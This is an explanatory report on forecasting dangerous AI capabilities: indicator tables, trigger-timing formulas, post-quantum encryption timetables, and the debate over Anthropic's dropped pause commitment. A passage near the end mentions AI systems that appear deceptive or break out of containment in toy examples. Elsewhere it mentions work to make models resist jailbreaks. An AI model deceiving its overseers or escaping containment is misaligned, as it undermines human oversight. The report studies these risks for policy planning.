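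Cyber tests are faster, but in either field a developer could use cheap component tests to decide when to start preparing and keep a limit evaluation ready to confirm the capability. A developer that waits for the limit evaluation before preparing loses most of the warning time.

### RAND's table of indicators

Sarma and colleagues recommend tracking several imperfect indicators together. Their table covers five areas, shortened here.

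| Area | What to watch | Status in early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Scores on reasoning tests where memorising does not help | Equal to experts on some tests, well below them on ARC-AGI-2 and FrontierMath |
| Automation of AI research | Share of research tasks that AI does, and its part in finding new directions | Large reported gains in productivity, with humans still directing the research |
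| Economic usefulness | Productivity, depth of adoption and national statistics | Some workers more productive, no visible effect on the whole economy |
| Investment in compute | Cost of training runs, and whether more compute still brings more capability | Leading runs cost $100 million to $1 billion |
| Sensitive capabilities | Results of national-security tests, as judged by government agencies | Broad knowledge, limited ability to carry out complex operations alone |

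Parts of the last column were out of date within months. In April, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown software flaws without human guidance. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, according to the ARC Prize results that Mowshowitz quotes. Sarma and colleagues had warned that annual assessments would be too slow if transformative capabilities emerge in the late 2020s. They want monitoring to resemble quantitative finance, with analysts following many indicators in real time.

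Using several indicators can reduce misses. In the earlier example, a trigger score of 60 misses 40% of dangerous successors and raises false alarms for 10% of the other models. If planners had two such indicators with independent errors and responded to either, they would miss 16% and raise false alarms for 19%. But the errors of AI indicators are unlikely to be independent, because many indicators rely on tasks that computers can mark. All of these could miss a capability that develops outside such tasks.

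Sarma and colleagues would use the indicators to prompt a reassessment, and advise against treating them as "trip wires" that automatically set off a response. They point out that policy did not change dramatically when models passed professional examinations and saturated tests meant to last for years. Another explanation for this is that nobody had prepared a response to those milestones.

### An index for the whole industry

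Most of these indicators describe one model or one company. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes a Capability Surge Index for the whole industry, modelled on a measure used by bank regulators. The regulators compare credit growth with the size of the economy, and consider making banks hold more capital when credit rises far above its usual trend.

The index starts from a quantity that Mehta calls effective compute-at-risk. For a model *m* it is

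ECAR(*m*) = *C*(*m*) × *A*(*m*) × *R*(*m*)

where *C* is effective training compute, *A* is the model's autonomy and *R* is its reach, meaning the share of users and other systems it could affect. *A* and *R* run from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous and most widely used systems in the industry. If *C* is 100, *A* is 0.5 and *R* is 0.1, the result is 5. Connecting the same model to more of the company's systems, so that *R* rises to 0.4, increases it to 20.

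A public coordinator would add up the figures for the most important laboratories and measure how fast the total had recently grown. Because this measures past growth, Mehta adds two faster inputs: models reaching thresholds on dangerous-capability tests, and the rate of improvement on standard tests of AI agents. The coordinator would have to respond publicly to a surge but could decide how much to require, so the rules would not tighten automatically. Bank regulators call this arrangement "guided discretion".

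An index like this could show several companies speeding up at once, which no company can see from its own data. But with relative scales, every leading system could become twice as autonomous and keep the same value of *A*. Only the compute figure or the two faster inputs could show the change. Mehta also acknowledges that the index cannot distinguish real acceleration from companies racing one another or copying ideas.

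The index is still a proposal, and the industry-wide reports it needs do not yet exist. Companies would also have reasons to report favourable figures, so Mehta wants standard scoring rules and outside audits. Bank regulators had decades of reporting to build on. Credit booms also develop over years, whereas Mehta expects AI capabilities to surge over weeks or quarters.

### Checking an indicator against events

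Researchers could test an indicator by listing dangerous capabilities that models have already acquired, choosing trigger values without using hindsight, and counting the months between each trigger and the capability. In November 2025, METR (2025) set related goals: to develop better predictors of capabilities that could lead to loss of control, and to understand how benchmark scores relate to real-world ability. Cotra's forecast was a narrower test because it compared the task-length trend only with later measurements of task length.

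OpenAI's first model to reach the company's High threshold for cyber capability did so in February 2026, and about seven months later OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. That is useful warning, but it is a single case, and OpenAI set both thresholds and judged when its models reached them.

A handful of cases can't establish that an indicator is reliable. If an indicator had given warning before each of three dangerous capabilities, its true miss rate could still be as high as 63% at the usual 95% confidence level. Ten warnings out of ten would lower that limit only to 26%. Until there are more cases, planners will have to choose indicators largely by the strength of the argument that each one should change before the capability arrives.

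## How early must a trigger fire, and what has to be ready beforehand?

A developer that has chosen an indicator must also decide at which reading to start work on the next safeguard. The choice depends on how long the safeguard takes to build and how much more capable models could become in the meantime.

### The highest safe trigger

Suppose a measured capability doubles every *d* months and the lead time is *L* months. Between the day the trigger fires and the day the new safeguard works, the capability doubles *L*/*d* times, so it grows by a factor of 2^(*L*/*d*). If it must not pass the existing safeguard's tipping point in that time, then

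trigger ≤ tipping point × 2^(−*L*/*d*)

If the lead time is 12 months and the capability doubles every 4 months, it doubles three times during the lead time, so the trigger can be no higher than one eighth of the tipping point. If the capability doubles every 2 months, it doubles six times and the limit falls to one sixty-fourth. The table gives the highest safe trigger as a share of the tipping point.

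| Lead time | Doubles every 2 months | Every 4 months | Every 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 12.5% | 35% | 59% |
| 12 months | 1.6% | 12.5% | 35% |
| 24 months | 0.02% | 1.6% | 12.5% |

Suppose a safeguard stops being adequate once models can complete tasks that take a person 64 hours. A trigger set at one eighth of that would fire when a model can do eight-hour tasks, which few models could do until recently. A trigger set at one sixty-fourth would fire at one-hour tasks, which plenty of harmless models can do, so reaching it is little evidence of danger. A developer who needs a trigger this low might as well start building the replacement safeguard now.

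The lead time includes the wait for the next test. If a developer tests every three months, a capability can pass the trigger just after one test and go unnoticed until the next. This delay can extend a 12-month lead time to 15 months. If the capability doubles every four months, the longer lead time lowers the trigger from one eighth to about one thirteenth.

The formula assumes steady growth. If progress speeds up after the trigger fires, models will reach the tipping point before the safeguard is ready. Planners can allow for this by using the fastest growth rate they consider plausible, as the river town did when it set its evacuation mark.

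Capability also grows in jumps, because companies release models one at a time. Suppose a new model appears every eight months and is four times as capable as the last, so capability doubles every four months on average. If one model scores just below the trigger of one eighth, its successor will set off the trigger with a score just below one half. The model after that will be past the tipping point, so the developer will have only eight months' warning, while the safeguard takes twelve months.

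The formula also only works for a quantity that can keep doubling, such as the length of task a model can complete. It doesn't work for a percentage test score, because a score of 60% cannot double.

A developer can turn the formula round to find out how much warning it has left:

months of warning = *d* × log₂(tipping point / present level)

A developer at a quarter of the tipping point, with a doubling time of 4 months, has 8 months before reaching it. If the safeguard takes 12 months, the developer can hold its model back for the other 4 or look for a stopgap that raises the tipping point. Under the earlier formula for misuse, a stopgap that halves the share of attempts that get past a safeguard doubles the amount of help to attackers that the developer can tolerate. If the help a model gives doubles every 4 months, that stopgap gains the 4 months needed.

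### A timetable based on quantum computers

In December 2026, organisations that protect the internet's encryption learned that a threat they had been scheduling work against for years could also arise in another way. Browsers, banks and messaging services use public-key cryptography to agree on secret keys and prove their identity over an open network. Its security depends on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in any useful time. A large quantum computer could solve some of them, so the US standards agency, NIST, has approved post-quantum standards based on different problems.

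The timetables for switching to these standards followed expectations about quantum computers. The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), an executive order of 22 June, cites them as the threat. It gives federal agencies until the end of 2030 to change how their most important systems agree on keys, and until the end of 2031 to change their digital signatures. National security systems follow separate rules. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that new purchases for those systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027, and that Google had set a 2029 target for its own switch.

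On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses had always been there, but the post-quantum standards do not have them. Both companies moved their own switch to those standards from "several years out" to the first half of 2027, with critical systems due earlier.

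The companies had told the US government first, and officials had already begun to respond. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which sets security rules for the most sensitive US networks, urged the operators of those networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch. The same day, the NSA and two other US bodies said in a joint statement that the discoveries affected some cryptography in use but did not present "an immediate and widespread threat" to it. Paoletto reported in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that eight technology companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, supported a faster switch.

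In Britain, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) called for urgent action but kept its existing timetable, which gives the highest-priority systems until the end of 2030. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Whitehouse saw no immediate threat and did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery. He also said that the deadlines "aren't optional" and that organisations could no longer excuse delay by arguing that quantum computers might never arrive.

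The discoveries announced in December affect algorithms already in use. They are separate from the lattice cryptography research that Anthropic published on 30 November, which concerns the mathematics behind two of the new standards and describes a theoretical attack that would need a quantum computer. NIST (2026) assessed that research and remained confident in its standards. Otto's article of 2 December linked the NSA's warning to the lattice papers, but the companies and Whitehouse have since said the two are unrelated.

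Officials did not name the affected algorithms, and the companies are withholding their methods. Soghoian (2026) complains in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that this left the public and security experts to work from fragments that might be wrong. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that Bitcoin plunged and cybersecurity shares soared as investors tried to make sense of the warnings. Experts whom Geller (2026) interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to move quickly.

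### How much warning was there?

An encryption algorithm stops being adequate when somebody can break it, whether with a quantum computer or with better mathematics. Planners who watched only quantum hardware would have had no warning of the December discoveries.

People following AI had a public sign about four months earlier. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published on 28 July 2026, described how researchers had used Claude Mythos Preview to find a much better attack on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and a new attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither result affected systems in use, but both showed that models could contribute to serious codebreaking research.

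The executive order gave agencies about 54 months to change how they agree on encryption keys. If codebreaking ability doubled every four months, it would double more than thirteen times in that period, so the trigger would have to fire at less than one ten-thousandth of the dangerous level. Nobody could learn anything useful by measuring codebreaking ability that far below the dangerous level, so the agencies had to start without a trigger.

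Anthropic and OpenAI have not published exact discovery dates, so outsiders cannot work out how much warning the companies had. Both companies reported their discoveries, whereas a hostile government would probably have kept the same finding secret and used it. The two companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests that others could too.

Anthropic and OpenAI gave themselves less than seven months, which is feasible only because much of the slow work was already done. NIST and outside cryptographers had spent years choosing and testing the new standards. The internet company Cloudflare already used post-quantum protection to agree on keys for 73% of human connections to its network, according to GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next* (2026). Those connections still used older certificates to prove a website's identity. Cloudflare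 now plans to finish its switch by the end of 2027 instead of 2029, and aims to be ready to issue a new kind of certificate by March.

The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), argued in July that this was the ideal time for AI to become good at codebreaking, because the move to new algorithms was under way and researchers could still test the candidates. He made an exception for the possibility that AI solves all the hard problems on which cryptography relies. The companies have so far only announced their new deadlines, and may miss them.

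### When the deadline comes before the danger

Secret messages need protection well before anyone can read them. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report the NSA's warning that adversaries already collect encrypted information to decrypt once they are able to. The latest year to start switching is therefore

latest start = year the code is broken − years the data must stay secret − years the switch takes

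Suppose an agency expects someone to break its code in 2036, its data must stay secret for six years, and switching to a new code takes four. It has to start by 2026. If an AI discovery brings the break forward to 2031, the agency should have started by 2021. If it starts in 2026 and finishes in 2030, an adversary who has recorded its messages since 2025 will be able to read some of them while they are still sensitive.

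This is why some organisations set earlier deadlines for part of the work. *Google Targets 2027 for First Major Post-Quantum Security Milestone* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in August Google Cloud planned to deal with this kind of stored data by 2027 and complete wider parts of the switch through 2028.

Stolen model weights create a similar problem, because a thief can later make the copy more capable with further training or better tools. If such improvements could make it four times as capable, a developer must have the weights protected by the time the model reaches a quarter of the dangerous level, and the trigger for building that protection must be set even lower.

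### Doing the slow parts early

When warning is shorter than the lead time, planners can do the slowest steps before the trigger fires. Suppose stronger protection for model weights takes 15 months: 2 to notice the trigger and decide, 3 for design, 6 for special equipment to arrive, and 4 to install and test it. With a doubling time of 4 months, the trigger can be no higher than about 7% of the tipping point. If the developer finishes the design and has the equipment delivered in advance, only 6 months remain, so the trigger can rise to 35% and be based on much better evidence of danger.

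Preparing early costs more the longer the developer has to stay ready. Suppose the design and equipment cost $10 million, and keeping them up to date costs $2 million a year. If the developer needed them and didn't have them, it would have to hold its model back for nine extra months at $20 million a month, or $180 million. Over five years the preparation costs $20 million, so it pays for itself if the chance of needing it in that time is above 11%. Over ten years it costs $30 million, and the chance has to be above 17%.

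This calculation counts only the developer's own losses. A developer that would release the model without the safeguard saves the $180 million and leaves the public with the risk, so it has less reason to prepare than society does.

Purchasing rules are often a cheap way to start early. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports the agency's warning that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later. An organisation that replaces a tenth of its equipment each year and requires new purchases to support quantum-resistant algorithms will have replaced everything in ten years without scrapping anything early. Without that rule, it may have to throw out equipment it has only just bought if it has to switch in a hurry.

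Acting early can also mean choosing the wrong replacement. An organisation that had adopted HAWK early would have had to change again after July 2026. The NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* therefore recommends the ability to replace one algorithm with another without rebuilding the system around it. This is useful whichever algorithm fails, including the new lattice-based standards.

To become agile, an organisation has to find out where it uses each algorithm, redesign systems that depend on a single one, and practise switching between algorithms. Chris Hickman, a security company executive quoted by Otto, expects this to be hardest for critical infrastructure operators that lack money and staff. His company sells products for this work, but the NSA also tells operators to start with an inventory of their algorithms.

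### What is worth doing at any date

Some preparations are useful even if the dangerous capability never appears. Planners have to justify the rest by the chance that it will.

| Preparation | Value if the capability never appears | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| List the systems that rely on each safeguard or algorithm | Helps with ordinary faults and upgrades | Staff time, since the list soon goes out of date |
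| Make safeguards easy to replace | Makes routine repairs faster | More complicated systems, with new ways to fail |
| Train people to test models | Improves everyday products | Salaries, and new tests as old ones become too easy |
| Keep offline backups and practise recovery | Helps after ordinary attacks and power cuts | Storage, and interruptions to normal work |
| Buy special equipment for protecting weights | Little, unless other systems can use it | The purchase price, and replacement as it ages |

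Backups and recovery drills are urgent for organisations that cannot rebuild their systems quickly. NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* reports a June 2026 joint statement in which intelligence agencies gave the timeline for such attacks as months, not years. The agencies told executives that their controls had to work during a real incident. In August, more than 100 companies gave a similar warning about hospitals, water treatment plants and other infrastructure in an open letter, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Some signatories sell AI or security services and could profit from the alarm, but a hospital that can restore its records is better off even if the warning proves exaggerated.

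Sarma and colleagues sort government policies by the evidence that should set their timing. They would fund innovation continuously, whatever anyone believes about when AI capabilities will arrive. They would adjust workforce policy as effects on jobs appear, and base safety and security measures on what models can do and whether that changes existing risks. But switching to new encryption takes years, so it would have to start before a model demonstrates the threat.

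They also warn that fixed investments, however sound, will not be enough if AI develops faster than expected. Governments also need to be able to withstand shocks, respond to unforeseen events and change their objectives. If AGI arrives within one to four years, as some credible forecasters expect, governments would have to speed up much of the preparation that Sarma and colleagues describe, or it might come too late.

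### Riding it out

Other researchers at RAND have proposed national strategies that do not depend on when AGI arrives. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, worry that a country might take dangerous risks if it believed the first to build AGI would gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Their strategy draws on the Cold War, when nuclear weapons that could survive a first strike stabilised the rivalry by giving each side less reason to attack first.

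Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to make its AI industry and infrastructure more resilient and to develop defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons. They aim to avoid disaster on any path to AGI and to keep as many options open as possible afterwards. They do not propose to win the race or to slow it down.

The strategy does not require knowing when a capability will arrive, but lead times still matter. Defences against fast-changing weapons take time to build, and a rival may see them as preparation for an attack. The comparison with nuclear weapons is imperfect because governments can count missiles far more easily than they can judge what an unreleased model can do.

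*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) makes an economic case for resilience. Jackson expects accidents and misuse to become a regular part of using AI, since companies are adding unpredictable systems to infrastructure that is already complex. The country with the largest benefit left after paying for the damage may therefore gain the most, even if it adopts advanced AI later than others.

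Suppose country A gains 100 units a year from advanced AI and loses 40 to incidents. Country B starts two years later with the same yearly gain, but it is more resilient and loses 20. A's net gain is 60 a year and B's is 80, so B catches up eight years after A began. If A instead loses 10 a year to incidents and B loses 5, B catches up 38 years after A began. Resilience therefore matters much more when incidents do more damage, as Jackson argues.

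The example assumes that both countries gain the same amount each year and that A's head start does not grow. If A used its early gains to build better AI, B might never catch up. Jackson's argument also applies mainly to futures between great abundance and catastrophe, where countries suffer damage and recover. It is less useful for a disaster from which nobody recovers.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan also emphasise resilience in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI to be transformative and its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think that when its effects are felt will depend largely on how fast people and organisations change. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this leads to superintelligence. They call for institutional reform and describe societal resilience as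 the most neglected defence against AI risks.

If AI changes society slowly, people may have more time to adapt than capability tests suggest. But slow-moving organisations can also be a danger, because defenders have to adopt new protections. A small group of attackers can start using a new model within days, while a hospital may need a year to approve, buy and install the software that would stop them.

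## Should a trigger bind the organisation that set it?

A trigger that fires early enough gives an organisation time to respond, but when it fires, managers may have strong reasons to carry on as before. Some people therefore want companies to commit in advance to a fixed response, usually a pause until the safeguard is ready. RAND's analysts prefer triggers that start a review and leave the response open. Karnofsky, who once promoted if-then commitments, now favours publicly stated safety goals, with no promise to pause if a company misses them.

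The best evidence comes from Anthropic. In September 2023 it became the first AI company to publish a policy of this kind, which included a commitment to pause. It dropped the commitment in February 2026.

### The case for a binding trigger

A manager with a finished model, waiting customers and a rival about to launch has a strong incentive to find a worrying test result unconvincing. The same manager would have judged it more calmly two years earlier, before these pressures arose. A binding trigger commits the organisation to that earlier judgement.

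A binding trigger also encourages preparation, because a company that cannot release its next model without a safeguard will work hard to build one. Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the 2026 rewrite of its policy, thinks this happened with the ASL-3 protections. Making the models resist jailbreaks took work from people all over the company, many with other priorities, and the policy made it clear to them that this was a company goal. He believes Anthropic would not otherwise have achieved such strong protection. He is an insider, but his judgement is more credible because he made it while arguing against the pause commitment.

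A purely commercial company keeps a promise only while breaking it would cost more than keeping it. Suppose a company has promised to pause, and pausing would cost $500 million while breaking the promise would cost $200 million in lost staff, customers and goodwill. The company will break the promise. If a law added a $400 million penalty, breaking the promise would cost $600 million, and the company would do better to pause.

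### What Anthropic first promised

Versions 1 and 2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set out AI Safety Levels, each with its own safeguards. Under version 1, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not meet the safety procedures for the next level.

An escape clause at first let Anthropic loosen its restrictions, but only in an "extreme emergency", as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic's example was a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, where AI would help with the defence.

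Version 2, from October 2024, widened the exception. Anthropic might now lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection, and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own model would then add little to the danger. If it lowered the safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall risk, including the risk from its own systems, and press the US government to regulate.

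Anthropic could also amend the policy. Version 2 extended the interval between tests from three months to six, after the company finished one round three days late. Anthropic said the longer interval would prevent rushed, poor-quality testing. In March 2025 it added a threshold for models that could help moderately resourced state weapons programmes, and split its threshold for automating AI research in two.

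### What version 3.0 changed

The 24 February 2026 rewrite separated what Anthropic would do on its own from what it thought the whole industry should do. The table shows the main changes that Williams and Freund describe.

| Part of the policy | Before | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Required if safeguards were not ready, subject to the escape clause | No commitment |
| Future safety levels | Safeguards for two levels beyond current capabilities | Safeguards for the next level only |
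| Protecting weights from state-level thieves | A future requirement | A recommendation for the industry |
| Automated AI research | Two thresholds, the lower requiring a written case that Anthropic had reduced the risks to acceptable levels | One threshold, with no commitment to write such a case |
| ASL-3 protections | Required | Still required |
| Safety goals | No public list | A Frontier Safety Roadmap of non-binding goals |
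| Risk assessment | Reports on individual models | Risk Reports every three to six months, including some models used only inside the company |

Anthropic kept its Responsible Scaling Officer, an anonymous channel for staff to report violations, and a yearly outside check that it follows its main procedures. It also promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor's better safeguards if the cost was comparable. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to govern the company, must approve any report that justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that a model adds little to the risk from other companies' models.

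The main reason for the change, according to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), is that total risk depends on every developer. If one company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. The policy says this situation had not yet arisen. Anthropic also thought that attaching heavy consequences to a threshold gave it an incentive to deny having crossed it.

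Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic has reversed its starting position. Under the old policy, it began with strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not match them. It now begins with weaker ones and will strengthen them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. The two rules have similar results when everyone knows how careful the competitors are. When nobody knows, which is common because companies keep their security and unreleased models secret, the old rule tends to lead to stronger safeguards than the new one.

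Smaller revisions followed. In April, version 3.1 stated that Anthropic remained free to pause whenever it thought appropriate. It also clarified that the threshold for automated research meant doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities, not doubling researchers' productivity. For example, if effective training scale normally grew ninefold in a year, it would grow 81-fold at double the rate. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3, in May, revised the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July.

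### The grey zone

When Anthropic activated ASL-3, it could not show that the risk was low. More than nine months later, Karnofsky wrote that, despite considerable work including a well-funded randomised trial, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He calls this gap the "grey zone".

Early supporters of if-then commitments, including Karnofsky, imagined a single threshold that a company would reach before it imposed serious risk but after it had evidence that could persuade governments to act. In the grey zone, a company that pauses has no such evidence. Karnofsky expects most people to see the pause as crying wolf and competitors to treat it as an opportunity.

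Suppose a company will call a model safe only if it is confident that the model adds less than 1 percentage point to an attacker's chance of success, and a government will restrict the model only if it is confident that the figure is above 5. A trial that puts the figure between −1 and 7 meets neither condition. A trial with four times as many people would halve the width of that range, to between 1 and 5, and still meet neither. If the true figure is 3, no trial will meet either condition, however large it is.

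More research can therefore shrink the part of the grey zone caused by imprecise measurement, but not the part caused by different standards of proof. Governments could reduce the second part by saying in advance what evidence would be enough for them to act.

The grey zone is a better argument against pauses than against triggers. Anthropic acted on the ASL-3 trigger while in the grey zone, using safeguards that it could afford and had spent months preparing. If safeguards like these prove unnecessary, the company has spent some money and annoyed some users, whereas an unnecessary halt to development could make it lose its competitive position.

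### Goals in place of a pause

Karnofsky objects mainly to what the old policy required at the next level. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that within two years its models would reach capabilities for which the policy seemed to require protection against state-backed attackers. He saw no plausible way to build that protection in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar. Staff could either try projects that were unlikely to succeed or improve security gradually and hope that the requirement would not apply soon.

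He concludes that a target motivates people best when it is ambitious but achievable. He says he runs five kilometres faster when he aims for a personal best than when he aims for a world record. The Roadmap sets goals of this kind, and if Anthropic misses one, it faces embarrassment and unhappy managers rather than a halt in training.

The drawback of this method is that it sets goals by what a company can do rather than by what the danger requires. If a flood authority planned only dikes it could easily afford, it might meet every goal and the town might still flood. Anthropic's recommendations for the industry are based on what the danger requires, but it does not promise to follow them if other companies do not.

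Karnofsky thinks a pause by one company could be right in some circumstances. He has written some of them down, but he is not confident enough in any definition to make it a commitment, and because the list is private, outsiders cannot check a company against it.

### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Mowshowitz thinks a trigger should bind the organisation that set it, though he does not argue that Anthropic should pause merely because it once said it would. He accepts that admitting the change early was better than quietly breaking the policy on the day it applied, but argues that people relied on the promise and that breaking it makes later agreements between companies and governments harder to reach. He also sees a large difference between the old escape clause and the new policy. The old clause applied when another developer had reached the danger first, or was about to, whereas under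 the new policy Anthropic may be the first to cross a threshold, without the safeguards it once required.

His evidence includes statements by Anthropic staff. Evan Hubinger, a researcher there, had told a critic that the conditions for a pause were very clear. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Hubinger has replied that he was describing where the lines were and had not said they would never move.

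Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, conceded that the company's early language, and statements by staff including himself, had made the commitments sound much firmer than they were, and that this deserved criticism. But he thinks version 3 is an improvement. In his view, voluntary commitments were partly meant to test rules before governments adopted them, so discovering that precise thresholds worked badly was partly a success. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, denied that the company had made a U-turn and said that stopping its training would not have helped anyone.

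Williams and Freund also began with a negative view and became more positive. They think openly dropping the commitment was better than keeping it and either pausing or using the escape clause. Anthropic believed a pause would leave it unable to do safety research on leading models. Using the escape clause would have encouraged it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot.

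They still expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They say a Risk Report that admits to such risks while defending the release would cause much less reaction than a pause. They also worry that Anthropic largely assesses its own work, and that other companies will weaken their policies without adding similar reports. They suggest commitments that Anthropic could have made whatever its competitors did, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability, and say it should push harder for regulation if competition is the problem.

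Public anger was the main means of enforcing the old policy, and it may be a weak one. On 18 November 2026, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, led a public statement criticising Anthropic's risk-taking. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the statement now has more than 1,000 signatories, including Nobel laureates. On 19 November, Anthropic began the largest stock market launch on record, which raised more than $81 billion.

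### RAND's case against trip wires

Sarma and colleagues see a problem with automatic responses because the same capability can call for different actions. A model that finds software flaws is more dangerous if attackers get it before defenders have repaired their systems. Sarma and colleagues would therefore ask, before choosing a response, whether a new capability changes the balance between attackers and defenders or defeats existing protections against biological weapons.

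RAND's other argument is that past AI milestones changed little policy. But that may count against reviews, because governments were free to reassess their policies each time and mostly didn't change them. Sarma and colleagues accept that triggers need to be explicit, and say that senior officials usually have to direct agencies to use forecasts in planning.

Reviews also take time. If a review takes two months and capability doubles every four months, the model becomes about 40% more capable during the review, so the trigger has to be set about 30% lower than one with an automatic response.

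The value of a review depends on how well people judge under pressure. In the earlier example of 100 models, the lower trigger score gave 9 correct warnings and 27 false alarms. Suppose a careful review dismisses 18 of the false alarms and one of the correct warnings. The review is worth having unless a miss does more than 18 times as much harm as a needless response. If managers who want to release their models dismiss 24 false alarms and 6 correct warnings, that threshold falls to 4 times.

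For a catastrophic weapon, a miss could easily do more than 18 times as much harm as a delayed release, which favours the automatic response. Karnofsky would answer that a needless pause can also reduce safety, if it lets a less careful company take the lead. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much a needless pause would reduce safety, which nobody has measured.

### Triggers that may already have fired

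To address the problem of moving thresholds, the short online post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* proposes that companies act as though they had written their commitments several years ago. Its example is a hypothetical 2020 commitment to pause if an AI appeared to behave deceptively, broke out of containment in a toy example, or showed some ability to act as an agent. Models have since done all of these things or come close. The post concludes that companies should pause until safety researchers agree on the right safeguards and the companies have installed them.

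The exercise is a useful check on gradual change. Chris Painter of METR has raised a related worry that, without clear thresholds, danger could grow slowly under version 3.0 and never set off an alarm. Mowshowitz quotes him comparing this to a frog in slowly heated water.

But nobody wrote these triggers in 2020, and in hindsight it is easy to choose conditions that models have already met. The trigger about agents would now cover everyday programming assistants, which suggests that it was never a good sign of severe danger. That supports Karnofsky's point that people choose thresholds badly years in advance. The condition for ending the pause is also very demanding, since researchers may never agree.

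A fairer version would use thresholds that companies have published. Until February 2026, one of Anthropic's thresholds was a model's ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely. An outside group could test the newest models against that definition and report whether the old trigger would have fired.

### The threshold Anthropic says it has met

On 9 November 2026, Anthropic said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet its remaining threshold for automated AI research, though it was uncertain. The next day, it told investors that it had met the threshold. Zinner reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) that Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

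Like a flood planner's trigger, the threshold can fire early, because version 3.4 covers progress that Anthropic expects as well as progress it has observed. The planned response, which does not include a pause, is to complete ambitious security research, record and analyse all critical AI development work, assess the models' behaviour, improve Anthropic's own attempts to break its safeguards, and publish Risk Reports that outsiders review.

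Anthropic slowed down anyway, delaying pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, revealed the delay on 30 November. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the main aims were to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that no security incident had prompted the delay. The company will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. It has also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026).

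Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, a competitor that kept going would extend it by about 30% in six weeks and about 9% in 14 days.

These delays are the best evidence so far that a company can slow down without promising to. They also show how much now depends on its leaders' judgement. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that stopping or pausing AI development is infeasible and undesirable, but that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. His statement does not specify what evidence would convince the company of that.

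In April, Mowshowitz promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. He did not say how long "extended" was, so his trigger is as hard to apply as some of the companies'. His response to Amodei, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), still calls Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate".

### What could decide between them

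Each position implies something about how companies will behave.

| Position | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Binding triggers | Companies that have not promised to pause will release models despite serious warnings | Several companies accept long, costly delays that no rule requires |
| Triggers for review | Fixed responses will often prove wrong for the circumstances, and reviews will lead to better ones | Reviews after clear warnings nearly always end with no change |
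| Public goals | Companies will meet demanding goals and report risks candidly | Companies set easy goals, or weaken them when they become expensive |

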